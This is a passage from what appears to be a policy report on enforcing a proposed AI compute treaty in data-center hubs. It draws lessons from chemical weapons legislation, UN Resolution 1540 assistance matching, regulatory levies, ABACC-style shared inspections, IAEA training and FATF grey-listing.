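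Governments report these figures themselves. The OPCW sends every party a questionnaire in the spring, and 136 replied in 2025. For the others, it generally kept the status from earlier years, however old. Kiribati, Niue, the Comoros and Lesotho all count as having the complete set, although their last updates were between 2010 and 2012, before the parties agreed on what the set was.

Some of the increase may also come from better reporting. Only 53 parties answered the questionnaire in 2014, compared with 136 in 2025. The OPCW moved Samoa and one other country into the complete group in the latest year, and says its closer contact with Pacific governments contributed to Samoa's update. But the number of parties reporting full rules for initial plant declarations fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. Countries have little reason to repeal such rules, so most of the fall probably comes from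 governments or the OPCW correcting earlier answers. The OPCW questions changes that look odd, but some national authorities have told it that they don't have a full overview of their own country's laws.

Even with perfect figures, we could not measure how much the OPCW's help achieved, because there is no comparison group. A government that sends in a draft for review already wants a law and might have passed one without help. Some of the progress may also be due to Resolution 1540, which covers chemical weapons as well. When more governments want a review forum than the OPCW can serve, it could choose among them by lot, then compare how many of the chosen and unchosen governments pass a law. With two forums a year, though, this would take a long time to produce an answer.

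### Why the drafts wait

Of the 63 parties without a complete set of measures, 59 have told the OPCW that they are working on draft legislation, so missing drafts explain very little of the delay. Some of those drafts have made little progress. Equatorial Guinea counts as having one under development, but its last update was in 2007. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned their earlier texts and are starting again.

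The OPCW gives several reasons why countries have not passed their laws:

- other issues seem more urgent;
- elections bring in new policymakers, who then need the convention explained to them;
- ministries disagree, don't coordinate or don't know how the process works;
- officials move on and leave no usable records for their successors;
- a few countries lack the technical expertise to write the draft.

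Model legislation helps only with the last of these. Visits for members of parliament address the more common problems, but the OPCW arranged only one in the year, for a single country. Money doesn't seem to be decisive either. Iceland, Andorra and San Marino aren't poor, but they have only some of the measures, and the OPCW says they too find it hard to prioritize the legislation.

A parliament can neglect a chemical weapons bill for years if the country has no chemical plants and nobody is asking for the law. A compute bill would get more attention in a hub, including from operators and state utilities that could lose from it, because data centers are already among the most discussed industries in Ireland and Malaysia. Hubs can pass laws quickly when they want to, as Ireland did with its AI statute, but an OPCW-style program would have little to offer a government that objected to the model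 law.

### What the hubs' chemical laws prove

The OPCW lists Ireland, Singapore, Malaysia, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as having every initial measure, and all six updated their status in 2025. Bahrain and Kuwait have only some of the measures and are still working on drafts, although both have been parties since 1997 and could easily afford legal help. Malaysia seems to have been the mentor in its pairing with Sri Lanka, since the OPCW names Malaysia first and names the more experienced authority first in the other two pairs.

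For a compute treaty, this is the most encouraging result from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The main hubs have already written a treaty on dual-use goods into domestic law, and at least one seems to know the subject well enough to teach it. If they joined a compute regime, their governments would probably already know what a national authority is.

The list doesn't date the laws, however, and some took years. The convention came into force for Singapore in June 1997, but Singapore's chemical weapons statute dates from 2000. Other laws may have met some of the convention's requirements in the meantime. If Singapore, with its capable administration, needed about three years for its main statute, 120 days is a very optimistic deadline for a compute law that parliament hasn't seen in advance.

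The seven measures also leave out most of what a data center hub would have to do, because they are the minimum for a country with nothing to declare. Rules on plant declarations, access for inspectors and protection of companies' secrets belong to a separate group of additional measures, which fewer countries report having. By July 2025, 118 parties had full rules on declarations by ordinary chemical plants, and 118 had full powers for inspectors to enter. Some of these countries have no known plants, so the totals don't show what share of the countries that need the rules have them. Singapore's statute covers both entry and declarations, but the country list published in the OPCW's overview gives each country's status only on the initial seven measures.

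A state can pass a complete statute and report every measure to the OPCW as adopted without checking declarations or visiting plants. The counts of adopted measures don't show how many declarations were corrected, sites visited or companies fined. Sri Lanka is also counted as having every initial measure, yet it took part in the mentoring program, which suggests that its authority still had things to learn about applying the law.

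Malaysia has a complete set of chemical measures, but its government could not say who was importing AI chips. The chemical measures require traders to report both imports and exports, whereas the chip permit doesn't cover imports, and a good chemical authority's experience can't fill that gap.

A compute treaty body should therefore count activity as well as laws. Each host state could report how many clusters operators declared, how many sites its officers visited, how many declarations they corrected and how long the corrections took. Inspectors could then ask to see the files for some of those cases. A government could still invent the numbers, but it would also have to fabricate many supporting records.

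### When the list of chemicals changed

The convention's schedules list the chemicals that parties must control, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add new entries to Schedule 1, including nerve agents of the Novichok type used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. This was the first change to the schedules since the convention came into force, and it bound every party from June 7, 2020, 180 days after the OPCW notified them.

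Five years later, the OPCW knew of only 82 parties (43%) where the change had taken effect in national law. Another 12 were working on it. The other 99 had either not made the change or not told the OPCW about it. The regional figures show that a missing law was only part of the problem.

| Region | Parties | With every initial measure | With the 2020 change known to be in force |
|---|---|---|---|
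| Africa | 52 | 25 | 13 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 19 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 17 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 21 |
| Total | 193 | 130 | 82 |

Every party in Eastern Europe has a complete set of measures, but only about half are known to apply the new list. Across all regions, at least 48 countries with complete laws are not known to apply it. The number that actually don't apply it may be smaller, since a country whose law updates automatically may never have mentioned that it does.

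The way a law refers to the schedules probably affects how fast the law can be updated. The OPCW found at least four methods. Some countries print the schedules in the act itself, so parliament may have to vote on every change. Others put them in regulations or in a national control list that also covers other goods, and a ministry can usually amend either. A law can also refer directly to the schedules in the convention, which can make changes take effect at home automatically. The OPCW has not published how many of the 82 countries used each method, so outsiders cannot measure how much time a direct reference saves.

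A compute threshold would need changing far more often than a list of nerve agents, because chips get faster and developers find ways to train the same model with less computing. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given model every year. After five years, a cluster just under the threshold could train a model that would have needed a cluster 32 times its size when parliament set the figure. The actual rate may be faster or slower, but even a much slower one would make a five-year delay serious.

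If some states changed their laws late, hosts would also have different thresholds. If Ireland had adopted a lower one and Malaysia hadn't, an operator could avoid declaring by operating in Malaysia, even though both countries belonged to the treaty. Governments might get faster with practice, since the chemical parties had never changed the schedules before. But a treaty shouldn't depend on that when the model law could solve most of the problem from the start.

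### A sketch of a model compute law

The seven initial measures are a workable outline for a compute statute, but several need changes because the statute would cover equipment that companies use legally every day.

| Initial measure | Equivalent in a compute law |
|---|---|
| Definitions | "AI chip", by performance and not by maker; "cluster", including when linked rooms count as one; "operator", as the company that runs the machines |
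| Control regime | Operators register every cluster above the threshold and keep the entry up to date; importers, exporters and anyone moving chips report the movement |
| Prohibitions | No undeclared clusters, false returns or unreported movements; a limit on training only if the treaty has one |
| Penalties | Fines in proportion to the value of the chips, and the power to suspend a site |
| Reach abroad | The law covers the host's companies as well as its citizens when they act in other countries |
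| Power to make regulations | A minister sets the threshold, the list of chips and the form of the return |
| National authority | One office collects the returns, with a right to see grid, customs and planning records |

The clause on conduct abroad needs the biggest change. Article VII requires states to apply their criminal law to their citizens in other countries, but has no similar requirement for companies. Companies own the large clusters, whereas an individual can make nerve agents in a rented house. If the clause covered only people, a Singaporean company could escape it by hiding a cluster in a country outside the treaty.

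A law with only these seven parts would suit a country with no large clusters. A hub would also need the equivalent of the chemical regime's additional measures, including protection for commercial secrets and a right of entry for its own officers and foreign inspectors. It would need two further clauses that have no obvious model in the chemical convention, one requiring landlords to name their tenants and another preventing landlords and tenants from citing a confidentiality agreement to withhold information from the authority.

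The threshold should be in a regulation and not in the act, with a fallback in case the minister does nothing. The act could put it like this:

> The minister shall set the declaration threshold by regulation. It may not be higher than the treaty threshold. If the treaty threshold falls and the minister has not made a new regulation within 60 days, the treaty threshold applies.

Suppose the treaty body lowers the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 on March 1, and a university runs a cluster of 12. If the act contains the number 16, the university does not have to declare its cluster until parliament amends the act, which could take years. Under the clause above, the duty to declare applies from April 30 at the latest. The regulation could give the university another month to prepare its return. A host could still set a stricter threshold.

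Some parliaments would reasonably object to letting an international body change a duty that carries criminal penalties, because companies need to know what the law requires and voters can't remove a treaty official. Ireland's constitution also gives parliament the sole power to make laws for the state, so an Irish act would probably have to set out how far the threshold could move. The act could address these concerns by requiring the government to publish each change, setting a lowest permitted threshold and letting parliament cancel a regulation by vote. But cancelling a regulation could put the country in breach of the treaty, so parliament should have to tell the treaty body when it does so.

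Definitions can also go out of date. If the law measured chips by total processing performance, as Malaysia's export rule does, a new design might score low and still be good at training AI models. The minister should be able to add such a chip by regulation. Terms such as "operator" are safer in the act, because they determine who can be prosecuted and are less likely to need changing.

Each hub would have to adapt the text. Malaysia's version would need to give a federal office access to files that Johor's planners hold. Saudi Arabia's would have to name state-owned operators and cover data embassies. In the UAE, the main duties should rest on federal criminal law because of the financial free zones. Ireland and Singapore would need fewer changes, mostly to fit the new office in with the regulators that already hold some of the records.

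The model law could also authorize the office to exchange chip sales and shipping records with other governments. But it couldn't require those governments to share theirs, so even a hub with a well-drafted law might still have to ask the US government who bought the chips in its data centers.

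## How the 1540 Committee matches states with help

The OPCW's lawyers read a country's draft law themselves, but the UN Security Council's 1540 Committee has only a few experts and mostly looks for another government or an organization to do the work. A compute treaty body could copy the Committee's arrangement cheaply because it would need hardly any staff for it. But judging by the Committee's record, a hub might wait two years for help or never get it.

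### A duty imposed without a treaty

The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on April 28, 2004, after investigators exposed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's secret sales of nuclear technology. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, Khan's network relied on Dubai as a trading hub for moving goods, though Dubai may not have produced any of them.

The resolution requires "all States to adopt and enforce appropriate laws" against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as quoted in WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022). States must also account for sensitive materials, guard them, and control borders, exports and goods in transit. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members without their signing or ratifying the resolution.

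Holmes (2014) describes Resolution 1540 as the Security Council overriding national lawmaking. Critics object that 15 governments wrote a permanent duty for more than 190 parliaments, when the Council normally responds to a particular crisis. In its defense, the resolution lets each state choose how to comply, and Holmes finds "ample wiggle room" in practice. The Council has also kept renewing the Committee's mandate, which now runs to November 2032. But the Council gave states no money for the new laws, and an early Stimson Center brief called the resolution a "sweeping, unfunded nonproliferation mandate".

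The major advantage of a Security Council resolution on compute is that it would bind countries that had refused to join a treaty, which are the most likely havens. It would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The MIRI draft already depends on American and Chinese agreement, but Russia could also veto a resolution, though it couldn't stop other countries from signing a treaty.

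The objection to the Council making law would also be stronger than in 2004. Most states had by then joined treaties against these weapons, but they have agreed on nothing similar for AI clusters.

A close copy of Resolution 1540 wouldn't produce a compute register, because states report their laws to the Committee, not their stocks of material. The resolution defines non-state actors as those acting without a state's lawful authority. If a compute regime used that definition, Saudi Arabia could argue that its state-owned company Humain was exempt.

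### From national report to request

A state first reports which laws it has and which it plans. By November 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent at least one report, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The number was the same a year earlier. Some reports are old, such as Liberia's latest, which dates from 2013 according to UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter about Resolution 1540.

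The Committee's Group of Experts then records the state's measures in a matrix, a table that lists each duty in the resolution beside the laws and penalties that meet it. Empty cells show where a state may need help, though the Committee doesn't treat the matrix as a grade. The Committee last revised the template in 2017, and South Korea has asked it to consider whether the template still suits current technology.

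The state can also write a voluntary action plan that sets out what it will do first. By November 2025, 39 states had submitted 48 plans. Most states also name a point of contact, an official or office that deals with the Committee. The Stimson Center's *1540 Points of Contact (POCs)* reports anecdotal evidence that some contacts only forward messages, while others coordinate all the work in their country. A compute hub would need a coordinator, because its planners, customs officers and grid company each hold different records.

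According to a guide from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, a state that wants help fills in a template, describing the help it needs and naming the relevant paragraph of the resolution. It can send the request through its UN mission in New York or include it in its national report or action plan.

The experts themselves can help with the paperwork, including the action plan and the request for help. If the state wants training, equipment or someone to draft a law, the Committee publishes the request on its website and tries to match it with an offer, but no provider has to accept.

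### One request, from Tajikistan

Tajikistan's request is one of the few with a published outcome. In 2021 its authorities reported seizing 133 pieces of nuclear material, tablets of uranium dioxide weighing 607 grams in total, from citizens who had allegedly planned to sell them. Rettori, Fert and Papadopoulos, who work at the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, describe what followed in UNICRI's *Domestic Controls* (2024):

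- In August 2022 their office received Tajikistan's request through the 1540 Committee.
- In August 2023, after further exchanges, Tajikistan also made an official request to a fund that the European Union finances and the office runs.
- In October 2023 the office sent a mission to Dushanbe to find out what the border guards needed.
- In October 2024 it delivered 30 personal radiation detectors and a four-wheel-drive vehicle, and trained 28 border guards for two days.

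The request led to help, but it took 26 months, more than six times the 120 days that the MIRI draft gives a host to file its first register. Almost half of that time passed before Tajikistan applied to the fund that paid for it. The help was fairly simple to supply, since the detectors are a commercial product and people can learn to use one in two days.

The account comes from the office that provided the help and dates from only two months after the delivery, so it can't show whether the guards have caught more smugglers. The package didn't include legal drafting, so it isn't evidence that matchmaking changes national law.

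### How many requests succeed

The 1540 Committee doesn't seem to have published how many requests providers have met, and it may not know. In the year to November 2024, only two states told it what had happened to their requests, according to its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2024). Four states submitted new or updated requests in that time.

In August 2025 the committee's chair counted 33 requests for help from 24 states, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. These were probably all the requests then listed, since so few arrive each year. UNICRI's regional figures for June 2024 add up to 29 requests, 14 of them from Africa.

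By November 2025, 46 states and 20 international organizations had offered help, while the Committee had received only five new requests that year. The offers may not fit the requests, and a general offer of training does little for a government that wants a specific law. But if matching worked quickly, more governments would probably ask.

Outside researchers mostly agree that the 1540 Committee's matching process works poorly. *Match or Mismatch?* compares the formal requests on the Committee's website with a Stimson Center database of assistance projects on border and export controls. A 2021 policy paper listed on the Stimson Center's *Assistance Support Initiative* page found that requests went unmatched even though hundreds of assistance activities were available. Comparing requests with available assistance can show that suitable help existed, but not whether the help states received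 changed their laws.

Buis and Martínez, writing in UNICRI's journal, cite earlier research finding that most assistance now bypasses the Committee. They add that this help tends to follow donors' priorities more than the needs states list in their requests. Both work with the Organization of American States, which runs its own assistance program, so they have some interest in this conclusion, but it agrees with Stimson's.

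The clearest examples of new laws come from outside the Committee's matching system. The same journal has a letter from the people who run the EU and US export control programs. Between them, these programs have held seven workshops on a draft law in Vietnam and helped Moldova pass one. The letter also lists Qatar's 2024 trade control law as progress, without describing what help Qatar received. Qatar could have afforded its own lawyers at any time in the 20 years after the resolution, so lack of money probably doesn't explain the wait.

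No published study appears to compare states that received help with similar states that asked and got none. The Committee's next comprehensive review, due in 2027, could make one possible, because the experts are updating every state's matrix for it. A researcher could check whether the cells for the duties each state requested help with filled up faster where a provider had accepted. With about 24 states, the result would be rough, and the matrix records whether a law exists, not whether anyone enforces it.

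### The 2024 redesign and the deadlock in New York

The Committee revised its matching procedures in 2010, according to the International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012). In 2022 the Council told it to review the system again. By March 2024 several Council members acknowledged that the effort had stalled, according to the Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years*.

The Committee finally approved an update in November 2024. The chair said it should make it faster to share requests, process replies and deliver help, but he gave no target times. Since 2026 the members have also agreed to discuss the findings of assistance reports every six months, which may help them notice stalled requests.

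Political disputes have also made the Committee's ordinary work harder. The Committee decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. In 2025 it went through six revisions of its annual program of work and adopted none. The United States blamed China, saying it was spreading a false story about export controls and trade, and accused Russia of keeping the Committee's experts away from conferences. China rejected the accusation. Russia argued that giving the Committee powers of control and oversight would be unacceptable.

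The members agreed on a 2026 program after a single draft. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who coordinated it, told UNODA that the text deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. But the expert group still had unfilled posts in mid-2026. Each vacancy matters because the group is small, with at most eight members in 2012. MacNaughtan also complained in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* that objections were still keeping the experts from outreach events.

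The Committee also had no chair. Council members failed to agree on leaders for any of the Council's subsidiary bodies in 2026, mainly because of a dispute over the Iran sanctions committee. Russia was retaliating, with China's implicit support, for the return of UN sanctions on Iran, according to an analyst quoted in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). Russia accused Western members of refusing to reconsider outdated sanctions. By August, this was the longest such gap since the Council began agreeing on chairs in 1979, according to *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council* (Gungor, 2026).

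The Committee kept working through the deadlock under the Council's monthly presidents, and it took part in 26 outreach events between August 2025 and March 2026. But a president who leaves after a month is unlikely to follow up with a provider about an unanswered request. It is worrying for a compute treaty that a dispute about Iran could leave a committee on chemical and nuclear smuggling without a chair.

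### A broker compared with a secretariat

Some of these problems would disappear if the Council's members got on better, and others would not.

| Problem | Main source |
|---|---|
| No agreed chair by August 2026 | Consensus politics |
| No program of work in 2025 | Consensus politics |
| Unfilled expert posts and missed events | Consensus politics |
| Requests that no provider accepts | Design, since every offer is voluntary |
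| Help that follows donors' priorities | Design, since donors pay and choose |
| No public record of results | Design, since few states report back |

But the two causes are related. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, credits the voluntary nature of the Committee's work with winning unprecedented political support for the resolution, but finds that it affects how well states carry out their duties. The Council might never have approved a Committee with the power to assign providers or demand results. Treaty drafters who copied the voluntary design to win over reluctant governments would probably get the same weak matching.

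The OPCW depends less on volunteers because its own lawyers review draft laws. In the 1540 system, a government with a draft would have to wait for a provider with available lawyers and a budget that covered that country. The OPCW can also learn from the drafts it reviews. If six governments misunderstand the same clause, its lawyers will notice and can change the model law, whereas six separate providers might each see the mistake only once.

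A broker can draw on customs officers, nuclear guards and prosecutors from dozens of countries, whom no small secretariat could employ. It also costs little when nobody asks for help. A secretariat doesn't guarantee new laws, either. Sixty-three parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention still lack some of the basic measures, despite the OPCW's help.

For compute, the secretariat should probably write the material that every host needs, such as the model law and a manual on counting chips. The 1540 Committee didn't publish its first technical reference guide, on export controls, until September 2025, more than 21 years after the resolution. States in a compute treaty would need guidance much sooner on questions such as whether two linked rooms are one cluster. A broker would be more useful for unusual requests, such as finding someone who can read Saudi grid data in Arabic and knows how AI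 servers draw power.

### What a hub short of engineers could get

One of the 1540 system's main weaknesses is that help has to fit a donor's priorities. A wealthy hub such as Singapore or Abu Dhabi could avoid this by paying for the help and choosing the task itself. It would then use the treaty body more to find experts than to get free help.

Money wouldn't solve the shortage of people, though. Few governments employ engineers who understand large AI clusters, and those that do would need them for their own sites. The United States and China could probably find some to lend, but a hub might not want officials from either country helping to run its national authority. A company could lend staff more easily, but those who know the equipment best often work for the operators or their suppliers.

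Short staff loans also suit some jobs much better than others. A visiting engineer could help write the definitions, design a method for sampling chips or examine one strange power reading, but routine visits need far more time. In the illustrative authority with 40 sites, engineers spend about 3,600 hours a year on visits, while someone on loan for four weeks would provide about 150. The benefits of training the hub's own staff would last longer, but a two-day course of the kind Tajikistan received wouldn't teach a customs officer to judge whether an operator's network diagram is accurate.

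The Latin American peer reviews that Buis and Martínez describe may suit hubs better. In these reviews, officials from two or three countries examine each other's laws and visit sites such as laboratories and customs posts. Singapore and Malaysia could do the same with their data centers. Each already holds records the other needs, and the visits would let their few specialists learn from each other's mistakes, though neither country would gain many engineers.

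Another problem is that the 1540 Committee publishes every request, which helps providers find requests but could deter hubs from making them. A published request would show operators that the hub couldn't check their declarations, and rival hubs could use that weakness to attract investors. It would also hurt a hub that wanted foreign governments to trust its register. A compute body could show requests only to approved providers, but outsiders would then find it harder to see which requests went unanswered.

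A slow matching system would also give an unwilling host state another excuse for overlooking clusters. A treaty should not pause its deadlines while a request for help is pending, and it should let international inspectors visit the largest sites in the meantime. A government that wanted help would lose little, because the inspectors would be doing some of the work it had asked for.

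## Other ways to supply missing capacity

A hub that requests help through a system like the 1540 Committee's depends on other governments' budgets and staff. It could instead make operators fund the authority, share inspectors with a neighbor, train its own people under a fixed plan or use checks that need few local officials. These remedies mostly suit a government that lacks the capacity to run the regime. The best precedent for dealing with a reluctant government comes from anti-money-laundering efforts.

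### Charging the operators

Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), already recovers its expenses through a yearly levy on the energy companies it regulates, as the Oireachtas' *Electricity Regulation Act 1999* (1999) allows. For 2025, the CRU's *Electricity Regulation Act 1999 (Electricity) Levy Order 2024* (2024) set the charge at 23.5 cents per megawatt-hour each for suppliers and generators. A megawatt drawn constantly for a year therefore costs the supplier and the generator about €2,060 each.

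A compute authority with 20 staff, at $150,000 each, would cost $3 million a year. In a hub with 1,000 megawatts of data centers, that is $3,000 per megawatt, less than the two Irish charges combined. One megawatt can run about 800 H100s, which would have cost roughly $25 million in 2025, so the annual fee would be about 0.01% of the price of the chips. Even if AI servers used only a tenth of the hub's capacity and their operators paid the whole bill, the fee would be about 0.1% of the chip price, too little to make any operator move.

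The fee should depend on metered electricity rather than declared chips, because a charge per chip would reward an operator for leaving some off its return. Under a useful rule in the Irish levy, the market operator or the meter registry certifies the quantities, and a company that doesn't submit its forecast for a quarter pays on 115% of the previous quarter's figure.

Big technology companies already pay such levies in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán, which regulates broadcasting and online safety, raised €28 million from levies in 2024, including €16.2 million from online services, according to RTÉ's *22 staff earn over €100,000 at Coimisiún na Meán*. The regulator's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) shows that it grew from 79 to 209 people that year and took an average of seven weeks to fill a post. At that speed, a compute authority could hire its first staff within the MIRI draft's 120 days, although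 probably few of the 3,000 people who applied to the media regulator were AI hardware engineers.

In 2024, however, its legal bill rose from €1.6 million to €5.8 million, more than the yearly budget of the 20-person office. The social network X has been challenging its online safety code in court. A compute authority would regulate companies just as rich, so its levy should be able to rise quickly or build up a reserve.

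A levy also doesn't give a regulator the freedom to hire. The CRU still needs two ministers to approve its staff numbers, and by July 2023 it had filled only 30 of the 74 new posts in its plan for 2022–24, according to a government answer to the Oireachtas. Coimisiún na Meán had to make a case to the public spending ministry for nearly 100 more people. A government that wanted a weak compute authority could collect the levy but refuse to approve the staff. To prevent this, the statute could let the authority hire up to a fixed number of people without ministerial approval.

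A budget of $150,000 per employee is probably enough. The CRU spent about €77,000 per employee in 2021, according to figures given to the Oireachtas, and the media regulator's staff costs were about €82,000 per employee in 2024. The difference could pay for engineers if public pay rules allowed it. But none of the hubs was short of $3 million, so the levy's main benefit is that a finance ministry can no longer use the budget as a reason for delay. A small drawback is that the authority would lose $300,000, or two salaries, if a 100-megawatt site left the country.

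### Sharing inspectors

Two countries that are each short of engineers could pool them. Argentina and Brazil did this in 1991, after years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programs, when they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Brazilian inspectors check the Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors check the Brazilian ones. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the workload:

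| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Inspections and design checks | 91 | 82 | 173 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |
| Inspectors on the list | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Inspectors called in | 28 | 27 | 55 |

ABACC's permanent secretariat has only 12 members, six from each country, and 11 support staff. The inspectors have other jobs in the two countries' nuclear industries and each work for ABACC about ten days a year. Their 543 days add up to fewer than three full-time posts. ABACC reported a similar number of inspections the following year, 119 compared with 112.

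An average ABACC visit takes about three inspector-days, a fifth of the 15 that the staffing formula assumes for a data center. The nuclear inspectors have the advantage of standard instruments and sites they have known for years. They also leave equipment in place, including 47 of ABACC's own cameras and 1,265 seals in 2024. The average was higher in Brazil because inspectors had to be at one power station almost continuously from April to September while used fuel was being moved. A large delivery of chips could increase a compute authority's inspection time in the same way.

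Singapore and Malaysia look like good candidates for a similar agency. Together they have about 125 operating data centers. Visiting each center once would take about 390 inspector-days (two full-time posts) at ABACC's pace, or about 1,900 inspector-days (nine or ten posts) at the pace in the staffing formula. Both countries could manage either staffing level.

Singapore's IMDA and a Malaysian ministry could set up a joint inspection committee without first creating a new agency. Ireland and Northern Ireland run a single electricity market, worth about €8 billion a year, under a joint committee whose staff work inside the two existing regulators (SEM Committee, *Annual Report 2024/2025*, 2026). Singapore and Malaysia could start the same way and decide later whether their committee needed its own secretariat.

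Outsiders may also be stricter than local officials, which would help if the host state is reluctant. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* studied a US rule under which federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank at fixed intervals. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because both examined the same banks on a fixed schedule, the difference can't come from federal supervisors getting the worse banks.

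The banking result might not carry over to Singapore and Malaysia. Argentina and Brazil had good reason to inspect each other closely, since each feared the other would build a bomb. An undeclared cluster in Johor would not threaten Singapore in that way, and both governments want to keep their data centers, so they could quietly agree to be lenient with each other. Argentina and Brazil don't rely on mutual suspicion alone, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects alongside ABACC. A compute pool would likewise need the treaty body to inspect alongside it. The pool should also avoid using industry employees as inspectors, as ABACC does, because they might be inspecting their employer's competitors.

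A pool shared by the Gulf states seems much less likely. Their largest state-backed operators compete with one another, and the governments backing them would also supply the inspectors. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain blockaded Qatar from 2017 to 2021. After the Iranian strikes, no Gulf government will want to share details of its sites widely. Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman might join a pool if the treaty body supplied neutral inspectors.

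Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, would be a better model for the Gulf in one respect. Its inspectors work for the European Commission, and companies that hold civil nuclear material report directly to the Commission, including those owned by the French state. A national ministry therefore can't quietly change a declaration before it reaches the inspectors. But EU governments accept this because they have given the Commission legal powers over their territory, and the Gulf has no comparable institution.

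Ireland already belongs to Euratom, so accepting a similar arrangement for chips wouldn't be very new. The European Commission (2025) says the latest Euratom rules, in force since July 6, 2025, take a "more graded approach". A European compute system could likewise require less of a university with three servers than of a cloud company. But the EU would first have to agree on a new law, and Ireland couldn't count on that happening within 120 days.

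### Training small nuclear authorities

A hub that doesn't want to share inspectors can ask an international agency for help building its own authority. In 2020 the IAEA began a program called COMPASS for countries with small or new nuclear authorities. The pilot ran until March 2023 in seven states, including Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, with support from 14 other states and the European Commission, according to the IAEA.

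COMPASS begins by assessing the country's laws, staff, training and handling of inspections. The IAEA says it then agrees a work plan with the government, including a timetable and checks on progress. The plan can combine legal help, courses, equipment and visiting experts. The 1540 system has no such plan, and Tajikistan waited 26 months for help from it.

In about the same time, Malaysia reviewed its nuclear regulations, wrote technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improved its staff training, according to an official of its atomic energy department quoted by the IAEA. She called the program "a game changer", but she took part in it and was quoted on the agency's own website. Her account covers documents and training, but not whether Malaysian officials now catch more errors. The program is also small. Its second round began in 2024 with four countries, none of them a data center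 hub.

For compute, COMPASS's two-year timetable matters more than its size. A treaty body that waited until the treaty was in force to start training a hub's staff would finish long after the first register was due, so it would have to start while governments were still ratifying. COMPASS helps countries that ask for it and are ready to agree a plan, but it has no remedy if a government then neglects the plan.

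The IAEA's other concession to small states worked badly. In 1974 it introduced the small quantities protocol, a simplified agreement for states with little or no nuclear material. In 2005 its board decided that the original protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a stricter text, but each state had to consent to changing its own agreement. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and could reach a conclusion for 175, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 all still had the original protocol. Oman replaced its original protocol only that year, and Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol altogether.

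Negotiators of a compute treaty would face the same temptation to exempt states with few chips. But such a state can acquire a great many within two or three years, as Johor did, and by then its government will have investors who want to keep the exemption. The exemption should therefore end automatically once the number of chips declared or delivered passes a set threshold.

### Peer review with a penalty

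The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and checks whether countries meet them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Heim and colleagues' suggestion that compute regulators could coordinate in the same way without a formal treaty. FATF is unusual in the consequences a country faces after a bad review.

Experts from other governments study a country's laws, then visit it to question officials, banks and prosecutors. They grade the country on 40 recommendations, which mostly cover laws and powers, and on 11 outcomes, which cover results such as convictions and confiscated money. A country with poor enough grades normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF can put it on the "grey list", a public list of countries under increased monitoring, and agree with it on an action plan that the country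 must complete to be removed.

Reviewers visited the UAE in 2019 and published their report in 2020, and FATF listed the country in March 2022. The government set up an office to coordinate the work, made companies register their real owners, and gave more resources to the unit that analyzes suspicious payments. It also investigated and prosecuted more cases and sent more requests for evidence to other countries. FATF removed it from the list in February 2024.

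This is the best evidence in any field that outside pressure can make a hub government enforce rules against its own commercial interests. The UAE had the money and staff to do these things before 2022, so it mainly lacked the will. Malaysia and Ireland might respond the same way to a compute list. A poor country might not, because a listing identifies what is missing without supplying it.

The cost of listing is harder to estimate. Kida and Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joins the grey list. For the UAE, with a GDP of about $500 billion, that would be $38 billion. But foreign direct investment in the UAE rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to about $31 billion in 2023, while it was on the list. It might have risen faster otherwise, and direct investment is only one kind of inflow.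 Still, the average probably overstates the effect on a rich hub that investors know well. The UAE may have cared more about its reputation as a financial center than about any immediate loss.

Critics of FATF say that governments learn to pass its reviews by adopting the laws reviewers look for and preparing officials for the interviews, then relax afterwards. FATF's own figures partly support this. In 2022 it found that about three-quarters of countries had satisfactory laws, up from just over a third in 2012, but that results were much weaker. It had started grading results in 2013 because laws alone were not enough. Some people also doubted the UAE's improvement. In April 2024 the European Parliament voted down a plan to take the country off the EU's separate list, and the UAE stayed on it until 2025.

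A hub would find it somewhat harder to rehearse for a compute review if the reviewers chose the sites and files themselves. It would have less chance to make itself look good in a count of chips in a randomly chosen hall than in an interview about banking supervision. But the reviewers would need to return without much warning, since a hub could prepare well for a visit every few years.

FATF's penalty is harder to copy. A FATF listing matters because thousands of banks treat payments from the listed country with more suspicion. To give a compute listing similar force, the US government could adopt a rule that automatically withdraws easy chip-licence terms, such as those the UAE received in July 2026, from any listed hub. But it would have to give up some of its freedom to reward friendly countries, and it has shown little sign of wanting to.

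Peer review is also slow. More than four years passed between the reviewers' visit to the UAE and the country's removal from the list. Over several years, peer review could change how a government runs its authority, but it couldn't deal with a suspicious cluster within a month.

### Checks that need fewer local staff

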